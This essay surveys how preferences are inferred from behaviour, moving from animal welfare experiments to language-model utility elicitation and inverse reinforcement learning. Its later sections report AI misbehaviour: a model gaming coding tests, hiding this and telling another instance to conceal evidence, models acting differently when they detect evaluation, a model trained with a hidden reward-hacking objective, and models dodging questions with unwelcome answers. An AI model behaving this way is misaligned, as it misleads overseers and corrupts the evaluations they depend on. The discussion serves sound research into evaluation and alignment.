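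Kwon and colleagues recovered the beliefs and rewards accurately from 500 trials, but the animal was simulated and planned exactly as their method assumes. Their result confirms that the calculation works, but it doesn't show that any real animal plans this way. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) proposes also looking for the inferred beliefs in brain activity, which would be a useful independent check, but it too tests the idea on simulated agents. Chen (2022), in the conference abstract *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies*, reports applying the method to real monkeys, but nobody knows the monkeys' true beliefs and rewards, so the inferred ones can't be compared with them.

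### Making the animal pay

Animal welfare scientists usually offer an animal a few options and see which it takes, rather than trying to infer everything it wants. This can correct human guesses. In 1965 a British government committee recommended against flooring hens' cages with fine hexagonal wire, which looked uncomfortable. When Hughes and Black gave hens a choice of floors in 1973, the hens preferred the fine wire to the heavier mesh the committee had favoured. Grandy's principle of humanity, which favours interpreting other minds as being as similar to our own as possible, would have led to the committee's mistake.

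A simple choice doesn't show how much a hen cares about what it chooses. In "Battery Hens Name Their Price" (1983), Marian Dawkins argued for borrowing a method from economics, in which the experimenter raises the price of an option and measures how much the animal still takes. The price is effort, such as the number of times the animal must press a lever or the weight of a door it must push. The *elasticity of demand* is the percentage change in the amount taken divided by the percentage change in price. Suppose the price doubles, and a rat goes from 100 food pellets a day to 95, but from 100 visits to a running wheel to 40. The elasticity is −0.05 for food and −0.6 for the wheel, so the rat gives up the wheel much more readily.

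For "Frustrations of fur-farmed mink" (2001), Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Catherine Clarebrough put weighted doors in front of a pool of water, toys, a second nest and other things that farms don't provide, as well as an empty compartment. The mink pushed more weight to reach the pool than to reach anything else. After a day shut out of it, they had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their urine, as they did after going without food. The cortisol measurement supports the preference inferred from the mink's choices, although treating a stress response as a sign of wanting requires a further assumption.

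Making the doors heavier guards against careless errors and trivial preferences, because a mink that wanders through a light door by accident is unlikely to push a heavy one. In effect, this tests whether behaviour responds to the stakes, as Boltzmann inference assumes. The empty compartment guards against mistaking a liking for pushing doors for a liking for what is behind them, since a mink that simply liked pushing doors would push that one too. Moving the options around guards against a habit of going to the same place.

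An animal that works hard to get something may be acting compulsively. Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise reported in 1985 that when rats could inject themselves with unlimited cocaine, about nine in ten died within a month. The rats were strongly motivated, but few people would conclude that they were getting what they wanted overall. An animal's choices also can't take account of consequences it doesn't foresee, such as an illness that develops weeks after a meal.

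The test also depends on the animal disliking the effort. Glen Jensen found in 1963 that many rats would press a lever for food while a dish of the same food stood open beside them. If an animal enjoys the work, or gains information by doing it, the effort is partly a reward, and the experimenter will overestimate how much the animal wants what is behind the door.

Another safeguard is to compare animals whose needs differ. In "Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens", Danbury and colleagues (2000) offered chickens two feeds, one containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy ones, and the lamest ate the largest share. A liking for the feed's colour, or a habit of eating from one side, should affect lame and healthy birds alike, so it can't easily explain the difference. Comparing thirsty mice with other mice in the labyrinth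 works the same way.

This design can cancel errors that nobody has identified, if both groups make them equally. But the experimenters have to know of a need that only one group has. They could be fairly confident that lameness hurts and that a bird in pain would be better off with a painkiller, because chickens resemble us in these respects.

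## Do the assumptions fit language models?

Language models learned to write from people, but they share none of the needs that help us understand a hungry chick or a lame chicken. Researchers can't, for example, make a model thirsty to test whether it wants water. But they can ask a model the same question thousands of times without it remembering earlier attempts, and for some models they can read the numbers the model computes when making each choice.

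### A choice rule that holds by design

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token it could write next, and the software then draws one at random:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is a setting called the *temperature*. If a model may answer only with the single token "A" or "B", its choice follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, with β = 1/τ, whereas the formula is a guess about how people choose. Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the formula is also the standard economic model of discrete choice.

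This helps an observer less than it seems to. In people, β measures how reliably someone picks the better option, but anyone running a language model can usually set its temperature. If the logit of A exceeds that of B by 1.39, the model chooses A 80 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 94 per cent of the time at 0.5, although the model itself has not changed.

A bigger problem is that the logits may not reflect the model's preferences. The logits divided by the temperature equal the log-policy reward plus a constant, so they only describe the model's behaviour. The temperature adds random errors, which Boltzmann rationality allows for. But a systematic error would already be in the logits, where it would look just like a preference.

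Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the logits behave like stable values. They had twelve models choose between investments with a stated expected return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently and hardly ever chose one with both a lower return and a higher risk. But moving an option to a different place in the list could change the value a model gave it. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than the others also sometimes changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Under the formula, this could not happen if each option had a fixed value, because adding a third option would leave the odds between the other two unchanged.

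These models therefore support the assumption that an agent chooses better options more often, but not the assumption that irrelevant features do not affect its values. Buchanan and Foster point out that the errors mostly affect the strength of a preference, so they change the model's choice only when the model is nearly indifferent.

People also respond to a poor third option, so some of the biases that psychologists have listed may carry over. But the list would need constant revision. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported that as language models grew, they increasingly made the mistakes people make on trick questions, until the ChatGPT models answered most of them correctly. In 2024, Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi found that when models got classic tests of human bias wrong, their answers often differed from the usual human mistakes. An observer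 who assumes a model's planner has human biases may therefore correct for errors the model doesn't make and overlook its actual errors.

### Errors on long tasks

Most work that people give to language models takes many steps. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models that fail at such work fail in the same way each time. They run a model on the same task at least 30 times and divide its error into two parts:

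error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and the variance is how much its results differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the variance as a share of the total error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose a coding agent passes a test on 60 per cent of its attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average is 0.4 below the target. The squared bias is then 0.16, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the error-incoherence is 0.24/(0.16 + 0.24), or 60 per cent. An agent that always fails the test has an error-incoherence of zero.

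Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Task difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because among attempts at the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were more incoherent but about as accurate. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. All these models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

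This seems to favour Boltzmann rationality, because random errors average out. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. So an observer can learn what the model usually does by watching many separate attempts.

Within a single attempt, however, the errors are not independent. Hägele and colleagues note that variance typically builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. An agent that misreads a file at step 5 may spend the next 200 steps repairing code that wasn't broken. An observer who treats those steps as 200 separate pieces of evidence will be almost certain that the agent wanted to rewrite that code, just as 20 days of cake led to overconfidence about Daniel. The results also count against the Boltzmann policy distribution, in which an agent picks a policy once and keeps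 to it, because a model may approach the same task differently on each attempt.

What counts as random also depends on what the experimenters vary. In the multiple-choice tests, each attempt used different worked examples in the prompt. If a model always reacts to certain examples in the same way, the effect counts as variance under this measure, but it would count as bias if every attempt used the same examples.

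Measuring bias also requires a right answer. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks that have one, and they acknowledge that bias is defined only relative to a target. If we don't know a model's goal, we can still measure how much its behaviour varies, but we can't tell how much of its consistent behaviour is a mistake.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

The best-known attempt to find out what language models want leaves tasks aside and simply asks them to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They showed them in pairs to 23 models, which had to answer "A" or "B". They then fitted a *random-utility model*, in which the utility of each outcome x varies around a mean μₓ with variance σₓ²:

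P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the first outcome 76 per cent of the time. Unlike the Boltzmann formula, this one allows a model to be more erratic about some outcomes than others.

The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models.

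The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the choices have the stable structure a utility function needs, but weaker evidence that the function describes what the model wants. An agent that always picked what it wanted least would be just as consistent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked a model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to those answers. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. The model cannot plausibly want what all these politicians want, and even when no politician is named, its answers may describe a character it has learned to play.

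The results on discounting are open to a similar doubt. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a sum between $500 and $30,000 later, and found that GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbola, as people's do. This match may not justify using the same assumption for models, because GPT-4o never receives the money or waits for it, and may only have learned how people answer such questions. The main analysis also left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

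Researchers also have to decide how to treat answers that depend on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it picked option A whichever of the two was listed there. It always chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that choosing "A" every time is how the model expresses indifference. They average over both orders, which turns such answers into a 50/50 split. Across many models, this made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices.

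That reading of the car example is plausible, but it still assumes something about the planner. Suppose instead that coming first adds a fixed amount to an option's logit. If a model prefers x by 1 and coming first adds 3, the model chooses x 98 per cent of the time when x comes first and 12 per cent when x comes second. Applying the Boltzmann formula to the average, 55 per cent, gives a preference of only 0.2. A method that estimates the position effect separately would recover the preference of 1. Both methods identify the preferred option, but their estimates of how much the model prefers it differ by a factor of five.

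### Do the preferences survive a change of format?

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities depend on the wording. They translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long passages of code. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from the different versions were highly correlated.

A high correlation over hundreds of outcomes can coexist with many reversals between similar ones. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) looks for these reversals by changing outcomes in small steps, such as increasing a quantity. Across the models tested, a curve that only rises or only falls fitted the preferences well, with an average R² of 0.932. But a stricter measure, which checks whether the preferences stay in the right order throughout, averaged 59.5 per cent, while a coherent model would score close to 100.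 The models mostly respond in the right direction, but an observer can't rely on any single comparison.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several hidden rankings predict a model's answers better than one does. The study asked open-weight models which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people an autonomous vehicle should sacrifice, and which of two cities or half-lives is larger, presenting the options in both orders and using several wordings. If the finding is right, a single reward function is the wrong thing to look for, and treating the variation it leaves unexplained as Boltzmann noise would hide the several rankings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the context in which people deploy a model also changes its measured preferences. Mazeika and colleagues' checks don't rule this out, because rewording a question changes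 the context only slightly.

A model that only states a preference also has nothing at stake. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models, up to GPT-5.4, perform the tasks the models chose. In one experiment, models chose between doing a certain number of items and doing twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

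In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, and they tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, which means they would choose an otherwise similar question without an unwelcome answer about 86 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues also found that the position of the questions strongly affected several models' choices, and they estimated this effect separately.

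This is stronger evidence than a stated preference, and it covers fairly recent models. But Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose, which leaves open what causes that disposition. A model may choose the shorter list because it dislikes sorting, or because it wants to get everything right and makes more mistakes on long lists. We could help tell these explanations apart by measuring whether the model's accuracy falls as lists get longer, and by offering it long lists that it can sort without mistakes.

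An inferred preference should also work as an incentive, as the pool did when mink pushed heavy doors to reach it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the utilities that researchers elicit from models and how the models behave. One explanation is that the utilities describe little more than answers to questionnaires. Another is that the model prefers the outcome but doesn't expect its effort to bring it about. In that case the utilities could be right and the assumed planner wrong, so the gap alone doesn't refute the utilities.

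### When the training reward is known

Researchers can train a language model on a reward they chose, then check whether inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) recovers it. This check isn't possible with people and animals, because nobody knows the true reward function of a person or animal.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, did this with models that they had trained to write less toxic text. The reward in training came from a published toxicity classifier. They then proceeded as follows:

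1. Give the same prompts to the original model and the detoxified one, and treat the detoxified model's answer as the preferred one in each pair.
2. Represent each answer as a list of numbers, and look for a weighted sum of these numbers that gives the preferred answers higher scores.
3. Find the pairs on which this reward function is wrong or nearly undecided, and apply stricter requirements to them.

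Patel and colleagues call the pairs in the third step "failures" and their method *failure-aware IRL*. The failures are the observer's errors, not the agent's, so the method doesn't model how a language model goes wrong. The rewards inferred by failure-aware IRL were closer to the known true reward than those inferred by standard IRL. When the researchers used these rewards to detoxify a model from scratch, they worked almost as well as the true reward.

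They also prove that the extra requirements shrink the set of reward functions that fit, but this theorem adds little. Standard IRL already requires the preferred answer to score at least as high as the other, and failure-aware IRL requires it to score higher by a fixed margin. Any reward function that scores the preferred answer higher can meet that margin if we multiply every reward by a large enough number, which changes no preferences. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

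The method's first step also makes an assumption about the planner, because it treats whatever changed during training as a preference of the model. This resembles Shah and colleagues' assumption that a person is close to optimal. If training also happened to make the answers shorter, the inferred reward might favour short answers.

A known training reward has a more basic limit as a check, because a model's preferences may differ from the reward it was trained on. Suppose a model learns to avoid a list of rude words. In training this may earn almost the same reward as avoiding toxicity, but outside training the model might write polite threats. If IRL then returned "avoid these words", it would describe the model correctly, but the comparison with the classifier would count that as an error and would have counted "avoid toxicity" as a success. A match shows that IRL can recover the training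 reward, which is useful for auditing how someone trained a model, but it doesn't show that the model's preferences match that reward.

Hägele and colleagues allow for the same possibility by dividing bias into the gap between a model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended.

A study of politeness suggests that training on feedback leaves much of a model's behaviour as it was. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, use a model that psychologists developed for people. Someone has baked a bad cake and asks how it tasted. The speaker can answer with one of four descriptions or its negation, such as "not amazing", and chooses an utterance u with probability

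P(u) ∝ exp(α·(ω_inf·U_inf + ω_soc·U_soc + ω_pre·U_pre))

The three utilities come from informing the listener, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between honesty and kindness. The weights ω show how much the speaker cares about each, and α has the same role as β. So the assumptions again include a Boltzmann planner, along with a fairly detailed theory of what people care about when they talk.

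Murthy and colleagues trained eight open models, one for each combination of two base models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The choice of base model seemed to affect the resulting weights more than either the feedback or the method did, even though one set of feedback emphasised truthfulness and the other gave more weight to harmlessness. Most of the change took place in the first quarter of training.

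In a separate test of commercial models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, instructions to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected direction, but further than the same instructions shift them in people. Because the weights move this easily, they are more convincing as a description of a model under particular instructions than of its preferences in general. The fitted weights predicted new answers with about half the squared error of randomly chosen weights. Random weights are easy to beat, though, and this result doesn't show that a model balances honesty against kindness in the way the theory supposes.

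### Cheating on a test

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered the ambiguity between aims and abilities when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

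GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimated time horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts. The last column gives the assumption needed under each treatment for the estimate to measure what the model can do by permitted means.

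| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have solved these tasks honestly |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on those it couldn't |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range | The model could have solved these tasks honestly |

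METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

At least three explanations fit a record of a model cheating on a task. The model may want to solve the task as set, and cheat only after finding that it can't. It may want a passing score and take the easiest route, whether or not it could have solved the task. Or it may want to follow the rules but misunderstand what they allow.

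Closing the loophole would help test ability, because a model that then solves the task was evidently able to. Stating the rules more clearly would test for misunderstanding. METR believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. But if a clear ban stops the cheating, that doesn't prove the model had misunderstood, because a model whose only goal is a passing score would also stop if it expected to lose the score by breaking the ban.

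Concealment is better evidence of a different aim. METR reports that the model tended to hide misbehaviour, and in some incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence. A model that had merely misread the rules would have no reason to do this. Still, those incidents came from OpenAI's own use of the model, so they don't explain every case of cheating in METR's tests.

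A model can also both lack the ability to do a task and have a different aim. Based on other benchmark results, METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far more capable than other leading models. The 270-hour figure is therefore probably much too high, and the model probably couldn't have solved some of these tasks honestly. But inability explains only why it didn't solve them. A model that wanted to do the task as set could have handed in its best attempt or reported that it was stuck.

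### Behaviour that depends on being watched

METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This casts doubt on an assumption behind every method so far, that an agent behaves the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. If Ruth took the detour only on mornings when she saw the observer, more observations would make the observer more confident about a habit she doesn't have.

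Santos-Grueiro (2026) formalises the problem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. An evaluation covers a finite set of situations, and the agent may respond to signals that it is being evaluated. If two hypotheses about the agent predict the same behaviour in every situation covered but different behaviour elsewhere, no test limited to those situations can distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro calls this *normative indistinguishability*.

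The theorem adds very little mathematically, because it assumes that two such hypotheses exist and the conclusion follows almost at once. The proof doesn't require the agent to detect the test, since an agent that never noticed the test could also behave differently in untried situations. Detection matters because it makes such hypotheses realistic. It also makes observing the agent in more environments a weaker remedy, because new environments that look like tests only produce more test behaviour.

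Santos-Grueiro's result concerns an observer who doesn't have the agent's complete policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes the observer does have it, and shows that the policy alone still doesn't determine what the agent wants. Learning the complete policy would therefore tell Santos-Grueiro's observer exactly how the agent behaves outside tests, but the observer still couldn't infer the agent's wants from it alone.

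One of Santos-Grueiro's examples involves both problems. Simulated agents cross a grid with deadly lava, and the tests always include a guardrail. One agent avoids the lava whatever happens. Another takes a shortcut past it when it sees too few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, the first failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. When guardrails were present only half the time, the failure rates were 0.024 and 48 per cent. Santos-Grueiro also describes a third agent, which relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. The second agent fails because it prefers to save steps, and the third because it plans badly in unfamiliar surroundings. The tests hide both kinds of failure, and a fall into the lava doesn't by itself show which kind of agent fell.

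Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer "refuse" when its instructions described an evaluation and "comply" when they described normal use. With the original instructions it did so every time. When Santos-Grueiro reworded them, it gave the intended answer in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases, and two thirds of its outputs contained neither answer. It had learned to recognise particular phrases rather than evaluations in general. The experiment shows that developers can easily build this kind of dependence into a model, but not that models acquire it on their own. METR's observations are more relevant to that question.

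METR adds that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. Better behaviour in tests would then no longer be clear evidence of better aims.

The most useful part of Santos-Grueiro's paper is a limit on how far behaviour in tests and in normal use can diverge:

V ≤ √(2·I)

V is the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between tests and normal use. I is the mutual information between the signal and the setting, which measures how much the agent can learn from the signal about whether it is being tested. Assuming tests and normal use are equally common, an agent that can tell them apart 57 per cent of the time has an I of about 0.01, and none of its behaviours can differ in probability by more than about 14 percentage points. If it can tell them apart 90 per cent of the time,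 the limit rises to 86 points. Evaluators therefore have a reason to make tests resemble normal use, and they can estimate how much doing so lowers the limit.

But even a small leak can hide bad behaviour. Suppose some detail appears in 3 per cent of normal uses and never in a test. This also gives an I of about 0.01, but a model that misbehaved only when that detail was present would pass every test.

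## Can a criterion that is not about humans do the same work?

If a model passes every test but would misbehave elsewhere, the cause is still inside it, so an observer might learn more by looking there. This is one of several proposals that don't depend on how humans think or err. If one of them worked, it would apply equally to Daniel, a moth and a language model. It would at least have to reject the explanations that fit any behaviour: that the agent wants nothing, that it wants to do exactly what it does, and that it wants the opposite of what it seems to want.

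### Looking inside

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. *Black-box* access shows the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. *White-box* access also shows the algorithm that produces the policy. With *labelled white-box* access, the observer also knows what each part of the algorithm is for, such as storing beliefs or preferences.

Theorem 1 is about black-box access. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong points out that two programs with identical outputs can contain different models of the world, so direct access to those models could distinguish agents that behaviour alone cannot. His other suggestions, such as looking for signs of regret, still rely on behaviour.

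Suppose the Alice who plays poker against Bob runs on a short program. It estimates the probability w that she has the better hand, scores a win at 10 and a loss at −5, and calls Bob's bet if the expected score is above zero, which means w is more than a third. A second Alice wants to lose to Bob. Her program scores a loss at 10 and a win at −5, but it mixes up the two players when it compares their hands, so it uses w as Bob's chance of winning. She calls and folds in exactly the same hands as the first Alice.

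An observer with labelled white-box access can easily tell the two programs apart. But without the variable names, the programs are identical. Each computes a probability, weighs 10 against −5 and calls if the result is positive. The variables in brains and neural networks don't come with names, so someone has to add them.

We could try to recover the names from what each number is connected to. If the 10 is connected to an image of Bob's pleased face as he collects the chips, Alice probably wants Bob and not the money. This inference is sensible, but it relies on an assumption about what wanting looks like inside a mind.

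Without such assumptions, the degenerate pairs return as bad ways of labelling the program's parts. If an observer labels almost the whole program "action selection" and leaves "preferences" as a part that only passes signals along, the result is the indifferent planner. Labelling almost everything "preferences" gives the greedy planner. Armstrong argues that these labellings are simpler because nobody has to specify where one part ends and the next begins. Dividing a program into reusable parts usually makes it shorter, which is one reply to Armstrong, but the parts that make it shortest need not be the ones that separate what the agent wants from how it plans.

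Armstrong's remedy is to add assumptions about preferences, for example that they change more slowly than beliefs. That seems right for most human values, but a thirsty mouse can lose interest in water within minutes of drinking and still remember where the water is. We could say that its lasting preference is for water when thirsty, but then we have already decided what counts as a change in preference.

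There may also be no single part of a mind that stores a preference. Nothing in an economy stores the inflation rate, which statisticians calculate from many prices. Preferences could likewise be something that observers calculate from many parts of a mind.

Even so, white-box access has helped in practice. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the known flaws of reward models, such as a supposed tendency to score recipes higher when they include chocolate. Four teams then tried to discover the model's objective. The three that could examine its internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The training data probably helped a lot, so the result doesn't show how much the teams could have learned from the internals alone.

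Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and observe the effect. In "Persona Vectors" (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues looked for traits such as sycophancy by comparing a model's activity under instructions to show the trait with its activity under instructions to avoid it. Adding the difference to the model's activity made the trait stronger. Anthropic's "Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model" (2026) reports that patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 correspond to emotions and that altering these patterns affected the model's preferences.

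These experiments can rule out the possibility that a program calculates a "preference" and never uses it. But they don't show whether a part is a want or a belief. For example, raising w makes Alice call more often, and so does raising the score for a win. Researchers had the same difficulty with the worms whose AFD neurons they destroyed. The names of the traits and emotions also come from human language, so a goal we have no word for would be easy to miss.

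Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple probes to predict a model's fitted utilities from its internal activity, and the probes worked better in larger models. But they trained the probes on the model's choices, so the probes would have learned any systematic error in those choices. Identifying preferences from internal activity therefore still requires a normative assumption about which internal role makes something a preference.

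### A goal the agent pursues unusually well

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, thinks that behaviour can reveal an agent's goals after all. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she proposes looking for a goal that the agent pursues well and that isn't contrived to fit it. *PreDCA*, another writer's summary of a talk by Kosoy, gives a formula for this. The probability that an agent with policy π has the utility function U, which here does the job of a reward function, is proportional to

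2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well as π on U)

The top of the fraction favours simple goals, and the bottom favours goals at which the agent beats nearly every random policy. If we express both in bits, a goal's score is the rarity of the agent's success minus the length of the goal. A success that one in 1,024 random policies would match has a rarity of 10 bits.

In an invented example, a strong chess player's policy takes 5,000 bits to describe. A random policy is the output of a random program, so simple policies are more likely than complicated ones.

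| Candidate goal | Length of goal | Rarity of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 200 | 600 | 400 |
| Nothing (zero reward) | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Whatever the player does | 5,020 | 5,000 | −20 |
| Losing | 203 | 0 | −203 |

The zero reward fails because every policy does equally well on it. Rewarding whatever the player does makes the player's success extremely rare, but describing that reward takes as many bits as the rarity adds to the score. A reward for losing fails because almost any random policy would do better than the player. All three degenerate rewards therefore score far below a reward for winning.

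Armstrong and Mindermann's simplicity prior couldn't do this because it measured the combined complexity of the planner and the reward function. Kosoy's criterion leaves out the planner and measures only how well the agent does.

The result depends on what counts as a random policy. If a random policy chose each move by tossing coins, its chance of matching the player's moves in millions of positions would be far smaller than 1 in 2^5,000, and "whatever the player does" would easily score highest. Some versions of Kosoy's measure avoid this by giving simple policies more weight, as in the table.

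A reader of Kosoy's article pointed out a different problem, which is that a short program can play chess perfectly by searching every possible game to the end. If it needs 200 bits for the goal and 400 for the search, a random program has a chance of about 1 in 2^600 of playing perfectly. No chess player, however strong, could then score much above 400. Kosoy expects to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts computing resources, which should assign exhaustive search a high complexity.

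She also doesn't claim that every object has a goal, and writes that there is no canonical way to give a rock a utility function. She hoped a perfect agent's goal would be essentially unique, and conjectured that it would be. A later note in the article says the conjecture is false as stated, although other versions may be true.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a related measure based on how well we can predict an agent's decisions by assuming it is optimising a utility function U. The measure handles the zero reward well, because a reward that makes every action equally good doesn't predict any particular decision. But a reward function that rewards whatever the agent does predicts its decisions perfectly, so someone must first limit the candidates for U.

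Kosoy's criterion has more trouble with systematic errors. Suppose the canteen phones Daniel one morning in five, and consider only the four policies that combine whether he pays to have the cake removed with what he eats when it's there. Refusing the offer and always eating cake is the worst policy if he wants salad and the best if he wants cake, while his own policy ranks third if he wants salad and second if he wants cake. If all four policies are equally likely, the chance that a random one does at least as well as his is three in four if he wants salad and two in four if he wants cake. Assuming the two goals are equally simple, the criterion therefore favours the conclusion that he wants cake by odds of 3 to 2.

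More evidence about the rest of Daniel's life could reverse this. Similarly, the chicks that chased a retreating bowl got less food than they would have by wandering about, but most chicks feed themselves well in ordinary surroundings. The observer has to decide how much weight to give each setting. And if an agent makes the same mistake nearly everywhere, it will count under this criterion as succeeding at something else.

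Christiano worried that a principled theory would imply that humans want reproductive success. Reproductive success is a serious candidate under Kosoy's criterion because it is fairly simple and people are much better at it than random policies. Suppose it takes 500 bits to describe, while a full description of what one woman cares about, including her friends and her violin, takes 10,000. The criterion favours the longer description only if her success at getting the things it lists is at least 9,500 bits rarer than her success at having descendants.

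The criterion may well rank keeping up her friendships and the violin above having children. If she uses contraception, a small change in her behaviour would give her more children, whereas few random policies would keep up both the friendships and the violin. But nobody can calculate how each goal scores, and goals that are short to describe, such as staying alive or having money, are strong candidates too. The criterion also assumes that an agent wants what it is unusually good at getting, which is a normative assumption and not always true of people.

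Another difficulty, which Kosoy points out herself, is that the inferred goal is presumably exact only for a perfect agent, and nobody can help a perfect agent do better. For an imperfect agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out whatever the helper gains by pursuing it more competently. She suggests giving the helper some advantage over the agent, such as more computing power, so that it could pursue the same goal without the mistakes that come from having too little time to think.

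### Errors as the best use of limited thinking

Psychologists have a similar theory of human error, called *resource rationality*. In "Resource-rational analysis" (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose that the mind uses the procedure h with the best balance of results and costs:

maximise E[U(result of h)] − cost(h)

The costs include time, effort and memory. A mistake can then be a sensible economy.

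Lieder and colleagues applied this to anchoring in 2018. In their model, people start from an irrelevant number, the anchor, and adjust their estimate in steps. Each step takes time and improves the estimate less than the one before, so people do best to stop early, while the estimate is still too close to the anchor. This helps answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that human error takes a lot of detail to describe. If many biases follow from one rule and a few facts about the time and effort thinking takes, an observer doesn't have to list them separately.

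For agents in general, the difficulty is knowing how much they give up to compare options. Suppose an agent can either take the first of two options without thinking or give up c units of value to compare them. If one option is worth v more than the other, and each is equally likely to come first, comparing them gains v/2 on average. So if the agent doesn't compare them, v is at most 2c. If c is 0.1, the agent must be nearly indifferent, but if c is 10, it could have a strong preference.

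Resource rationality rules out some degenerate explanations. An agent that wants nothing would never spend resources comparing two options, and an agent that spends them and then takes the better option doesn't want the worse one. But any behaviour still fits a perfect planner that uses no resources to plan and wants to act exactly as it does. And if the observer may choose freely how many resources each procedure uses, Theorem 1 applies again. We can assume that every procedure except the agent's actual one uses too many resources, and any reward function will then fit.

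Economists have studied a version of this problem for attention. In "Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition", Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean (2015) show which patterns of choice are consistent with some cost of acquiring information. They assume the observer already knows how much the person values each outcome, so their result helps the observer infer the costs, but not infer both the costs and what the person wants from the same choices.

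Psychologists can measure some of the demands that thinking places on people independently, for example by timing them or giving them something else to remember. It's less clear what to measure in other minds. A standard language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token in a text of a given length, whether the question is easy or hard. It can write out more reasoning, and we can count the tokens, but the count doesn't show whether the model tends to save them. It may have learned to do so if training penalised long answers, but without such a penalty we would be guessing that a hasty answer was a way to save tokens.

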